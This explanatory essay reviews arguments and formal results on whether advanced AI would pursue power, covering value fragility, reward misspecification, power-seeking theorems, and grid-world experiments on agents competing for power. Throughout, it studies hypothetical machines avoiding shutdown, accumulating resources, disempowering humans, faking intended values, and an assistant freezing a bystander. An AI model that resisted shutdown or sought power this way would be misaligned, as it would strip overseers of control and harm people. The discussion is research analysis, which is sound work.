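Unlike energy, which is a single good, human values have many parts. As Grace recounts it, Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 post that value is "fragile", because leaving one part out of a utility function can lead to a future very far from what people want. If a machine's utility function included everything people value except avoiding boredom, its preferred future might be one perfect moment repeated again and again.

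Grace replies that this shows only that value is lost when a part of it is set to zero. It is little evidence about smaller errors, which she thinks are more relevant to machines that learn from large amounts of data. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never forget the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. In her view, leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when trying to write down human values from memory. She also says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic.

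*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a possible case. In its main example, a machine can pursue a final goal that brings a large reward, but it must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designers' reward function is correct except that it also gives the machine a twentieth of the large reward for each step it spends in an intermediate state that is useful only as a means to the goal. If the large reward is 1,000 and the wait is 100 steps with almost no reward, pursuing the goal earns about 10 points a step on average, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50. The machine therefore stays there and never pursues the goal, like a saver who comes to value money for itself and never spends any.

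This example shows that a small error in the reward can have severe effects, but not that such errors are common. The mistaken reward is small compared with the one large reward for reaching the goal, but the machine can collect it at every step, so over time it adds up to more.

Another weakness of Grace's comparison with faces is that it is less reassuring about a machine that optimises hard than about one that imitates people. A program that generates typical faces mostly stays close to the photographs it learned from, but a machine that searches for the world with the highest score may end up far from anything in its training data, where errors in what it has learned could be much larger. Grace also allows for a worse case, in which training produces a machine that only pretends to have the intended values, while its real values could be almost anything.

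The philosopher David Thorstad asks how large an error would have to be. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but hardly a threat to humanity. He describes two much more serious kinds of misalignment:

- **Catastrophic underweighting:** the machine treats some forms of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should.
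- **Rapid swamping:** the machine values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of human disempowerment.

Suppose a machine counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points. If each paperclip is worth 1 point, a million and one paperclips outweigh the loss. If the first paperclip is worth 1 point and each one after it is worth half as much as the one before, all the paperclips the machine could ever make are worth less than 2 points in total, so they can't outweigh the loss. The machine could still underweight disempowerment, for example by counting it as a loss of only 1 point.

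Thorstad doubts misalignment will reach either level. He notes that agents usually have several goals and won't pursue one at any cost. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He accepts that machines have learned the wrong goals in experiments. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such examples often depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error the argument requires.

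Thorstad also discusses an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to test treatments. He put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that language models can consider things their instructions leave out. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act with real power, and it might understand a moral reason without giving it enough weight. Thorstad's argument shows that misalignment alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe, but it does not settle how badly misaligned future machines will be.

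### Limits on what the machine wants

Designers could also try to keep a machine's desires modest. Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is a problem for this approach, but a very small concern for people can stop the checking. Suppose success is worth 1 point, there is a 1 percent chance that the machine has miscounted, and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check is worth 0.005 points, the sixth about 0.00016 and the seventh about 0.00008. A machine that cares only about success always has a reason to check again. If it also counts the harm each check does to people as a loss of 0.0001 points, it stops after six checks.

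Such a tiny concern is enough to restrain this machine because the machine has so little left to gain, but it would not restrain one that wants unlimited paperclips. Bostrom's objection still applies if the checks harm something the machine gives no weight to, which brings back the problem of neglected variables.

Another reply is to build a machine that accepts any plan with, say, a 99 percent chance of success, instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". The machine would not need to keep checking once it reached 99 percent. However, the threshold doesn't rule out harmful plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that a satisficer might build a powerful second machine to carry out its task, since this would very reliably pass the threshold.

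Deadlines help by making long-term investments pointless, as they are for the player in a timed chess game. But a machine with a deadline may also ignore damage that appears later, and it may choose harmful methods because they are fast. In Russell's cancer example, the machine gives people tumours because that is the quickest way to find a cure.

Limiting a machine's goal to one place may not protect other places. A machine that cares only about its own factory is indifferent to everywhere else, and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a machine may strip regions it is indifferent to for resources. A small factory can use only so much, so the machine's needs may be limited, but it may still meet them at its neighbours' expense unless something also limits where it can act.

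A side constraint rules out certain acts or results however much the machine would gain from them. If a rule requires the machine to leave the human at least 60 of 100 units of energy, it keeps only 40 for itself, even if it gives her welfare no weight. But it will leave her exactly 60, so if she needs 65 in a cold winter, she goes short. The rule also protects only her energy, so the machine still has a reason to take her water if it would gain by doing so. Almost any act has some chance of leaving her with less than 60, so a rule that allowed no risk would stop the machine from doing almost anything. Designers therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

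In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He writes that a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly are enough to assure catastrophe. This goes further than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which guarantees a large loss only under certain conditions. Russell proposes instead a machine designed to satisfy human preferences that starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people say and do.

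Such a machine has a reason to be careful with things whose value it doesn't know. Suppose the water manager could gain 100 points' worth of steel by taking the village's water. It estimates a 10 percent chance that this would harm people by 2,000 points and a 90 percent chance that it would do no harm. The expected result is 100 − 0.1 × 2,000, or a loss of 100 points, so it leaves the water alone. It could also ask the villagers. Russell reports that such machines generally behave in a "minimally invasive" way and have no incentive to stop people from switching them off.

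The guarantee that such a machine benefits people depends on assumptions about its initial beliefs. If the water manager starts out certain that nobody needs the village's water, the villagers' protests won't change that belief, and it will send every tonne to the steelworks.

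## Whether most possible desires favour gaining power

Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle permanently in one of two corners. We don't know what it wants, so we draw a utility for each of these three end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest utility, and two of the three are in the room, so the machine prefers the room to shutdown two times in three. If the room had 99 corners, it would do so 99 times in 100.

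This is the simplest version of the third claim in the chain, that the machine has reason to seek power. The room is usually a better choice than shutdown because it leads to several states, while shutdown is only one. This holds even if the machine has no fear of shutdown or liking for rooms. The count assumes that the utilities are independent and that each corner is a separate state, and critics have attacked both assumptions.

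### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues developed this kind of counting into a general theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. The model has finitely many states and actions. At each step the machine picks an action, which together with the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives the machine R(s) points for each step it spends in state s. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

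Later rewards may count for less. A discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step away and about 0.35 ten steps away. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted total that any policy can achieve from state s, and an optimal policy achieves it from every state.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well the machine could do, on average, across many reward functions:

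POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the machine cannot control the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The main example has two rooms. From its starting state the machine can shut down, go left or go right, and it can never return to that state. Each room has an entrance that leads to an upper and a lower state. In the right room the machine can stay in either of these or move between them. In the left room it can stay only in the lower state, because it must leave the upper one after a single step. The table gives the POWER of three states when each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

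| State | What the machine can do there | POWER | POWER when γ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower state, left room | Stay, or alternate with the upper state | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | about 0.58 |
| Lower state, right room | Stay, or move to the upper state and stay there | 2/3 | about 0.67 |

One uniform draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. The left room's average falls between these because the machine can collect the upper state's reward only every other step.

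These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward function considered rewards being shut down, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most reward functions" in a way that doesn't depend on picking one distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. "Most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first option as favour the second.

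For example, suppose a function gives 1 point to one of the eight states and nothing to the rest. It has eight relabellings. If the machine cares only about its long-run average reward, two of them favour the right room, two favour the left room and one favours shutdown. The other three put the point on the starting state or an entrance, where the machine can't stay, so its choice makes no difference. Left and right tie here, which the definition allows.

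The first result is that if everything the machine could do from one state has a counterpart among the things it could do from a second state, then the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most reward functions. The second result is that going right tends to be optimal compared with going left if the futures on the right include a copy of those on the left and the machine has no other way to reach either room.

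The proof pairs up reward functions. If going left is better under some function, swapping the rewards of the left room with those of the matching states on the right makes going right better. After the swap, going right is worth at least as much as going left was before, because the right room allows everything the left room allows. Going left is now worth at most what going right was worth before. Every function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many functions favour right as favour left.

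Exact copies of this kind are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues have a broader result for machines that maximise their long-run average reward. If such a machine can reach several states where it could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. A robot might pause in the centre of a room, but for most reward functions it won't stay there permanently. Since the machine can never leave the shutdown state, it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive over dying at once, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

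"Most" can also mean much more than half. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proving that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the relabellings in a toy environment from the earlier paper. In the two-room example, such a fraction arises because the machine could stay forever in three states besides shutdown, so shutdown can be the single best of the four in at most a quarter of the relabellings. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

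The effect depends on how far ahead the machine looks. At γ = 0 it considers only the next step, and shutdown, left and right are equally likely to be best if their rewards are independent. This fits Grace's point that machines with short horizons have less reason to gather resources.

### When more options do not help

An optimal policy does not necessarily seek POWER, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the machine can reach three end states. Another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those end states, but more directly. With uniform random rewards, the second action is better two times in three, because the first is a longer route that is better only when the third end state has the highest reward.

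POWER can also overstate what a real machine can do. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a second version of the measure, based on the best policy the agent knows about. By this measure, an agent may have more power in a place with two options it understands than in one with three options, two of which it would never discover how to reach.

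Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase would permanently remove some of the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover optimal policies in finite environments that the machine can observe completely. The paper acknowledges that trained machines are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. It conjectures, but does not prove, that far-sighted optimal machines tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and it offers no formal account yet of when seeking POWER disempowers others. It also states that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power.

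### Drawing desires at random

Gallow tests the idea differently. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what it would then be likely to choose.

He samples the machine's desires under three assumptions about D(W), the number representing how much the machine likes a world W. The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world. D(W) is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. And knowing how much the machine likes some worlds gives no information about how much it likes the others.

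Gallow's worlds contain more detail than Turner and colleagues' states. They include what the machine did as well as where it ended up, so a machine that loves calculating pi might prefer not to stop to seize resources, even if it would calculate the same number of digits either way. He argues that real machines face decisions of this kind. It follows that for any available act, infinitely many possible desires make that act the best one.

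He proves that under these assumptions the machine is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. This is because every set of desires that favours A has an equally likely mirror image that favours B. In the mirror image, a world whose value was above the expected value is the same distance below it, and vice versa.

Even if the two acts in every pair are equally likely to be preferred to each other, three or more acts may not be equally likely to be preferred overall. Gallow finds three biases.

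The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose each D(W) comes from the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. To an outside observer, the expected utility of an act then has a standard deviation of σ times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. This is σ for an act with one certain result, but only 0.1σ for an act that could lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability, because the high and low values mostly cancel out. If a machine has one certain act and two of these uncertain ones, it picks the certain act about 48 percent of the time and each of the others about 26 percent, though the certain act is also the worst of the three about 48 percent of the time.

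Gallow shows that in a decision between n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen. This minimum is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

Gallow's second bias is towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose the machine can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them, after which it will certainly choose a. Two of the three possible histories begin with the machine keeping its desires, and it keeps them if either of those two is the best. If the values of the three histories come from the same continuous distribution, this happens two times in three, as with the room and the shutdown state. He claims only that the chance is better than even in this decision, though he expects the same mechanism to operate in many others.

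The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. A machine might be offered ten prizes, one a day. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next, and it has to take the tenth if it gets that far. Gallow considers two kinds of chooser. A "resolute" chooser picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. Nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so it waits on the first day nine times in ten. A "sophisticated" chooser works out what it would do later and compares the first prize with the result. It also waits nine times in ten, because it takes the first prize only if that prize beats the best of the other nine.

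Gallow does not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list (survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources). There might even be a bias against some of them. For example, a machine that improves its own thinking can't easily predict what its improved self will do, so the improvement may leave more to chance.

Even the bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's cases, a machine can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it chooses again between the same two options. All else equal, a resolute machine with random desires will probably play, because many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option. A plan to play ten rounds has about an 84 percent chance of killing the machine.

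It is also unclear whether the three biases make human extinction more likely. A future without people might be more predictable, but a plan to kill everyone depends on how people respond, which could be very hard to predict. Other agents also tend to force decisions on a machine, so it might face fewer choices without them. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow notes that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

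Gallow's results are much like those of Turner and colleagues, and both support a tendency to keep options open. The researchers disagree about whether this is a tendency to seek power. Gallow points out that more options take more effort to consider, and that having more of them than others do could cause resentment and competition. If power instead means the ability to pursue one's ends without any drawbacks, he thinks it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles are useful to anyone who can have them for free.

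### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow posted an earlier draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and readers challenged these conclusions in the comments. The most important exchange concerned his result that random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts. For a resolute chooser, the result applies to whole plans, so random desires are no more likely to favour a plan that begins by acquiring technology than any given alternative.

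One commenter imagined a machine that acts over a million steps and can improve its technology early on. The commenter thought most random desires would favour doing so, since it gives the machine more control over the future. Gallow replied that two of the biases he had described would have opposite effects here. If upgrading allows more choices later, more plans begin with it, which makes the machine more likely to upgrade. But those plans may also be less predictable, which makes upgrading less likely. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

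The commenter then accepted the result about whole plans but objected that people care about a different question, whether the best plan is likely to *begin* with acquiring technology. Suppose there are ten plans, each certain to lead to a different world, and eight of them begin with a technological upgrade. If the values of the worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each plan has an even chance of beating any other and a one in ten chance of being the best. But there is an eight in ten chance that the best plan begins with the upgrade. Gallow's result about pairs of plans is correct, and it is compatible with a strong tendency towards the same first step.

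The commenter also suggested a version of the case meant to remove both effects Gallow had mentioned. The machine makes a long series of small changes to the world, with no uncertainty, and an early upgrade makes each later change ten times as large without altering the number of actions. The commenter thought most random desires would still favour the upgrade. That doesn't follow if the value of each possible history is independent of the others, because the same number of plans begin with each first action. It is plausible if similar worlds have similar values, because small changes then lead only to worlds of similar value, while large ones give the machine more variety to choose from.

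Several commenters objected to the independence assumption. A machine that loves a world with a million paperclips will presumably also like one with a million and one. Allowing for such links between desires can weaken or strengthen the case that most desires favour gaining power. In the opening example, if the machine always values the two corners of the room equally, they are effectively a single end state, and its chance of preferring the room falls from two in three to one in two.

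Another commenter thought the idea of "most goals" was arbitrary. They argued that the only distribution of goals that matters is the one produced by the training methods engineers actually use, and that it is far from obvious those methods would produce dangerous goals. Gallow answered a similar objection by saying he had picked the most natural distribution he could find, to be charitable to the thesis. If it was the wrong one, he wanted to know which distribution would make power-seeking likely.

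### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. The conclusion is that a superintelligence would have a reason to acquire them, almost whatever its goals.

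Sharadin accepts the first step. For example, if I want to stay dry, I have a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. He questions the second step, because its truth depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers probabilistic accounts, which explain promotion in terms of the chance of achieving the goal, and accounts based on how well an act fits the goal. He argues that accepting either kind of account undermines Bostrom's conclusion.

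On a probabilistic account, whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the action is compared with. The milk-delivering machine from Gallow's example could buy a fleet of vans. This might make you more likely to get your milk than if the machine did nothing, but it would make a quick delivery less likely than if the machine walked to the shop. If any improvement over doing nothing counts as promotion, then resources promote a great many goals, but we can infer little from this about what a machine with better alternatives would do.

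Philosophers have also used arguments of this form to reach hopeful conclusions. Sharadin mentions Immanuel Kant, who on one common reading held that agents with limited abilities sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have reason to want a world where people help one another. A machine might share this reason, but only if it too sometimes needed help.

### From useful to catastrophic

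Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires much more than these theorems provide. He separates three claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

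The first two claims match Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what it would be rational to pursue. The third also concerns degree. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money, but like most people, he has no interest in ruling the world. Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad finds that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish it.

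Turner and colleagues' theorem mostly concerns shutdown. If a machine is already trying to disempower humanity, its avoidance of shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop it, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues define POWER as the ability to achieve one's goals, and a machine could seek that ability to help people or save the whales. Their conjecture about machines that accumulate resources would help explain why a machine would try to disempower humanity, but Thorstad notes that they offer little argument for it.

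He also gives a counterexample that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the machine does only harmless things like counting sheep. The machine can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the machine could do in either room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the opening example, a Dreamland with 100 states would contain the best of the 102 end states about 98 percent of the time.

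Thorstad says defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If most machines really would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated machine would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as one because they are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. The argument that it would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

The second answer seems right, and it undermines the bare count, but it does not affect Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. That robot avoids being unplugged because it wins no games while unplugged, and it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason, however many sheep were there. The argument relies on a causal connection between staying active and getting what the machine wants, so it requires some assumption about what the machine wants, which counting over all possible desires was meant to avoid.

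Thorstad's third objection is that a machine acts on the desires it has, so how it would act if its values were relabelled is little guide to what it will do. He doubts a possible reply, that a machine with safe desires is lucky because it could so easily have ended up with one of the many dangerous arrangements. He uses his own values as an example. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice, but it doesn't follow that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more possible crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous.

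Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely in practice than others, and they note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his critique, replies that this claim needs an argument. Without one, he writes, the theorems show at most that designers should apply some judgment.

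### What training leaves open

Counting only the goals that a machine could plausibly have after training is the most direct way to answer the objection about relabelling. A chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider the goals consistent with the rewards a machine received in training. They assume that the machine learns one of these goals and then must choose in a new situation whether to shut down. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the machine is likely to avoid shutdown.

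Suppose training has fixed the value a machine gives to shutdown, but not the values of some new states it could reach by staying on. Each new state's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the chance that at least one new state has a higher value than shutdown.

| Value training gives to shutdown | 2 new states | 20 new states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | over 99.9% |
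| 0.9 | 19% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 18% |

Training the machine to value shutdown helps a great deal when it has only a few unfamiliar options. When it has many, even a fairly high value for shutdown may not be enough, since the machine will probably value one of the new states more. Defenders can use this to answer the objection that the counts ignore training. Training can rule out most of the dangerous relabellings and still leave a dangerous choice likely if it doesn't determine how the machine values a large number of new possibilities.

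The answer assumes that the new values are independent draws. If training also teaches the machine what makes familiar states good or bad, and it applies the same standards to new ones, the number of new states matters much less. Thorstad's old lady is an example, because a decent person who hears of a new crime doesn't assign it a value at random. Thorstad cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. This makes it less likely that a much more capable machine would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong, but he acknowledges that one could still argue it wouldn't be motivated by that understanding.

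Thorstad also argues that the later theorems, including Krakovna and Kramár's, show only that agents would keep their options open and avoid shutdown, not that they would pursue power. A machine that refuses to be switched off is a serious problem for its owners, but an argument that it would cause a catastrophe must also show how much power it would seek and how much that would harm everyone else.

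## Whether power for the machine is power lost to humans

In Thorstad's summary, the standard argument holds that machines will be motivated to seek power, "thereby disempowering humanity". This inference depends on the fourth claim in the chain, that more power for the machine leaves less for people. If the machine seeks power over humans, the claim is true almost by definition. But the theorems about power-seeking concern the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and one agent can gain this ability without anyone else losing it. For example, a new road lets everyone in a village reach more places. Energy, by contrast, is rivalrous, meaning that when one agent has more, another has less.

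### Ordering a pizza

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty.

Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if one suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend could therefore get any pizza. By Tarsney's definition, they all have absolute power, and no one's power reduces anyone else's.

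Now suppose nobody defers, and one friend insists on olives while another insists on a pizza without them. If the first can get olives whatever the second does, the second can't get what she wants. Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous in such cases, since one person can get her way only if the other can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power will then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. He leaves the question of exactly when this happens to future work.

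Someone loses out only if the friends disagree and are stubborn. If they are stubborn but all want mushrooms, none of them can change the order, but none of them wants to. They would notice their lack of power only if somebody's tastes changed.

The meek friends' power is also fragile, because each has it only because the others are willing to give way. If one friend stops deferring, the rest lose their absolute power, even though nothing about them has changed. Likewise, a very powerful machine that always deferred to people would take no power from them in Tarsney's sense, but they would keep their power only as long as the machine kept deferring.

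### When one side's gain is the other's loss

It is easiest to prove that power is rivalrous when the agents' desires are strictly opposed. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) adapts Turner's measure of POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is the highest reward she could get, averaged over her possible goals, if the other players kept their current strategies.

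Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar if the sides match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins the dollar, but the second could win it by switching to tails. Each player can win the dollar if the other's strategy stays fixed, so their POWER adds up to two dollars, although only one dollar can be won. If both toss their coins instead, neither can win more than 50 cents on average, and their POWER adds up to one dollar.

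Stavrianos and Turner prove that this happens generally in games where the rewards always add up to the same amount. The players' total POWER exceeds that amount only when someone plays badly enough for others to exploit. Better play leaves a player's own POWER unchanged but reduces her opponents'. One commenter disliked the implication that people collectively have more power when everyone plays badly. Turner answered that this reflects something real, since a skilled opponent makes fewer mistakes for you to exploit.

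Humans and machines are rarely opposed as strictly as these two players. Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that in other games too, when one player gains power, another tends to lose it. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, suggests that the scarcity of POWER depends on how well the players' goals agree. But it reports a proof only for games in which the players' rewards add up to a fixed total, and a partial result that POWER is not scarce when all players receive the same reward.

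### A human and an AI on a grid

For their series of posts *Experiments in instrumental convergence* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo ran experiments on the cases in between to investigate whether AIs would compete with people by default if the AIs learned faster.

In the first two-agent experiments, a simulated human and a simulated AI move around a three-by-three grid. Each can be on any of the nine squares, so there are 81 joint states. Each agent's reward function assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to each joint state. The human learns the best policy for her rewards while the AI moves at random, which represents a world where nobody has built a powerful AI yet. Harris and Suo then freeze her policy and train the AI to do as well as possible against it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results, which gives a two-agent version of the POWER formula.

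When the two agents have identical rewards, their POWER is equal in every state. The human benefits more from the AI's freedom than from her own. Her POWER is 0.9206 when she is in a corner and the AI is in the centre, where it has the most options, but 0.9139 when she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. She can trust the AI to use its options for her benefit, and it uses options better than she does.

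When the rewards are independent, the human's POWER falls as the AI's options grow, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The correlation between the two agents' POWERs is about −0.5, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise and fall together). The AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is, because the AI can exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly.

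They also tested partly aligned goals by giving the agents identical rewards in some draws and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWERs reached zero when about 20 percent of the draws were identical, though they caution that this figure depends on how the two cases are mixed. A correlation between rewards is also a crude measure of alignment, because two agents could agree about most states even if the AI's favourite state was one of the human's worst.

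The agents in these experiments can walk through each other, but they still compete because the rewards depend on both agents' positions. When the AI moves, it changes how much each square is worth to the human. She might get 0.9 points for standing on a square while the AI is in the corner, but only 0.1 while the AI is in the centre.

Although the goals in this experiment are called "independent", each agent cares where the other one stands, and the chance that they have the same favourite among the 81 states is only one in 81. By the definition of conflict used earlier, their desires almost always conflict. If each agent cared only about its own position, the AI could neither help nor hurt the human, and her POWER would be the same wherever the AI went. The result applies to agents that rank states of a world they share, as in the simple model, and gives no reason to expect rivalry between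 agents whose concerns are separate.

### What happens when the agents can block each other

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, moved the agents to a maze with 31 squares and 961 joint states. They used only independent rewards, and compared short-sighted agents (discount factor γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). They then barred the agents from occupying the same square, so that one could block the other. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

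| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made the interests of short-sighted agents slightly less opposed. When two agents stand next to each other, each blocks one of the other's moves, so both benefit from keeping their distance. In one position, the rule lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 because the AI next to her now blocked her path.

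Far-sighted agents became more opposed under the same rule, because the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in either of the two squares where it could cut her off, and her POWER was much lower there than elsewhere. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised γ above about 0.9, and an AI that looked less far ahead gained nothing noticeable from standing where it could trap her. Without the rule, far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones, so a long horizon did not by itself make the agents more opposed.

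The experiments favour the AI by design, because it adapts perfectly to the human while she keeps using a policy she learned before the AI existed. If she could relearn, she would do at least as well against the AI's final policy, although it could then adapt to her again. Harris and Suo think the model is useful as a limit case, in which the AI already dominates, but not for the earlier period, when humans and AIs might be more evenly matched.

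The AI also has all the relevant information about the human's policy. A reader asked what would happen if two agents wanted the same house built but couldn't see into each other's minds. Each might protect itself and gather resources in case the other got the house wrong, until they were fighting over materials for a house they both wanted. Harris and Suo replied that they could conclude little about this from their model. They also say their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples" and not on a systematic investigation.

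### Helping one person at another's expense

Later experiments on power between agents often use a measure called empowerment, which is the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what happens afterwards. If two people are in locked rooms and only one has a key, she has more empowerment, even if she never uses it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, note that when several agents each try to maximise their own empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. In some scenarios, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses some.

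Whether one agent gains power at another's expense depends partly on their relative strength. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two pendulums joined by a tendon, each trying to maximise its own empowerment and treating the other's movements as interference. When one was stronger, it came to dominate the other, but when their strengths were similar, they cooperated, even though neither had the goal of helping the other. The result suggests that the same motive can lead to domination or cooperation depending on the balance of strength, though two pendulums are far simpler than a society.

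*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests an AI assistant that helps one person while someone else is nearby. A user and a bystander walk around a small grid towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind of training took the bystander's interests into account. The researchers checked whether the bystander had less empowerment with these assistants than with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 for each set of abilities.

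| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Assistants with more abilities did not always disempower the bystander more often. In the left-hand column, those with the most abilities did so least often. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less.

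The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two kinds of training. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant's calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, so it had little reason to freeze the bystander.

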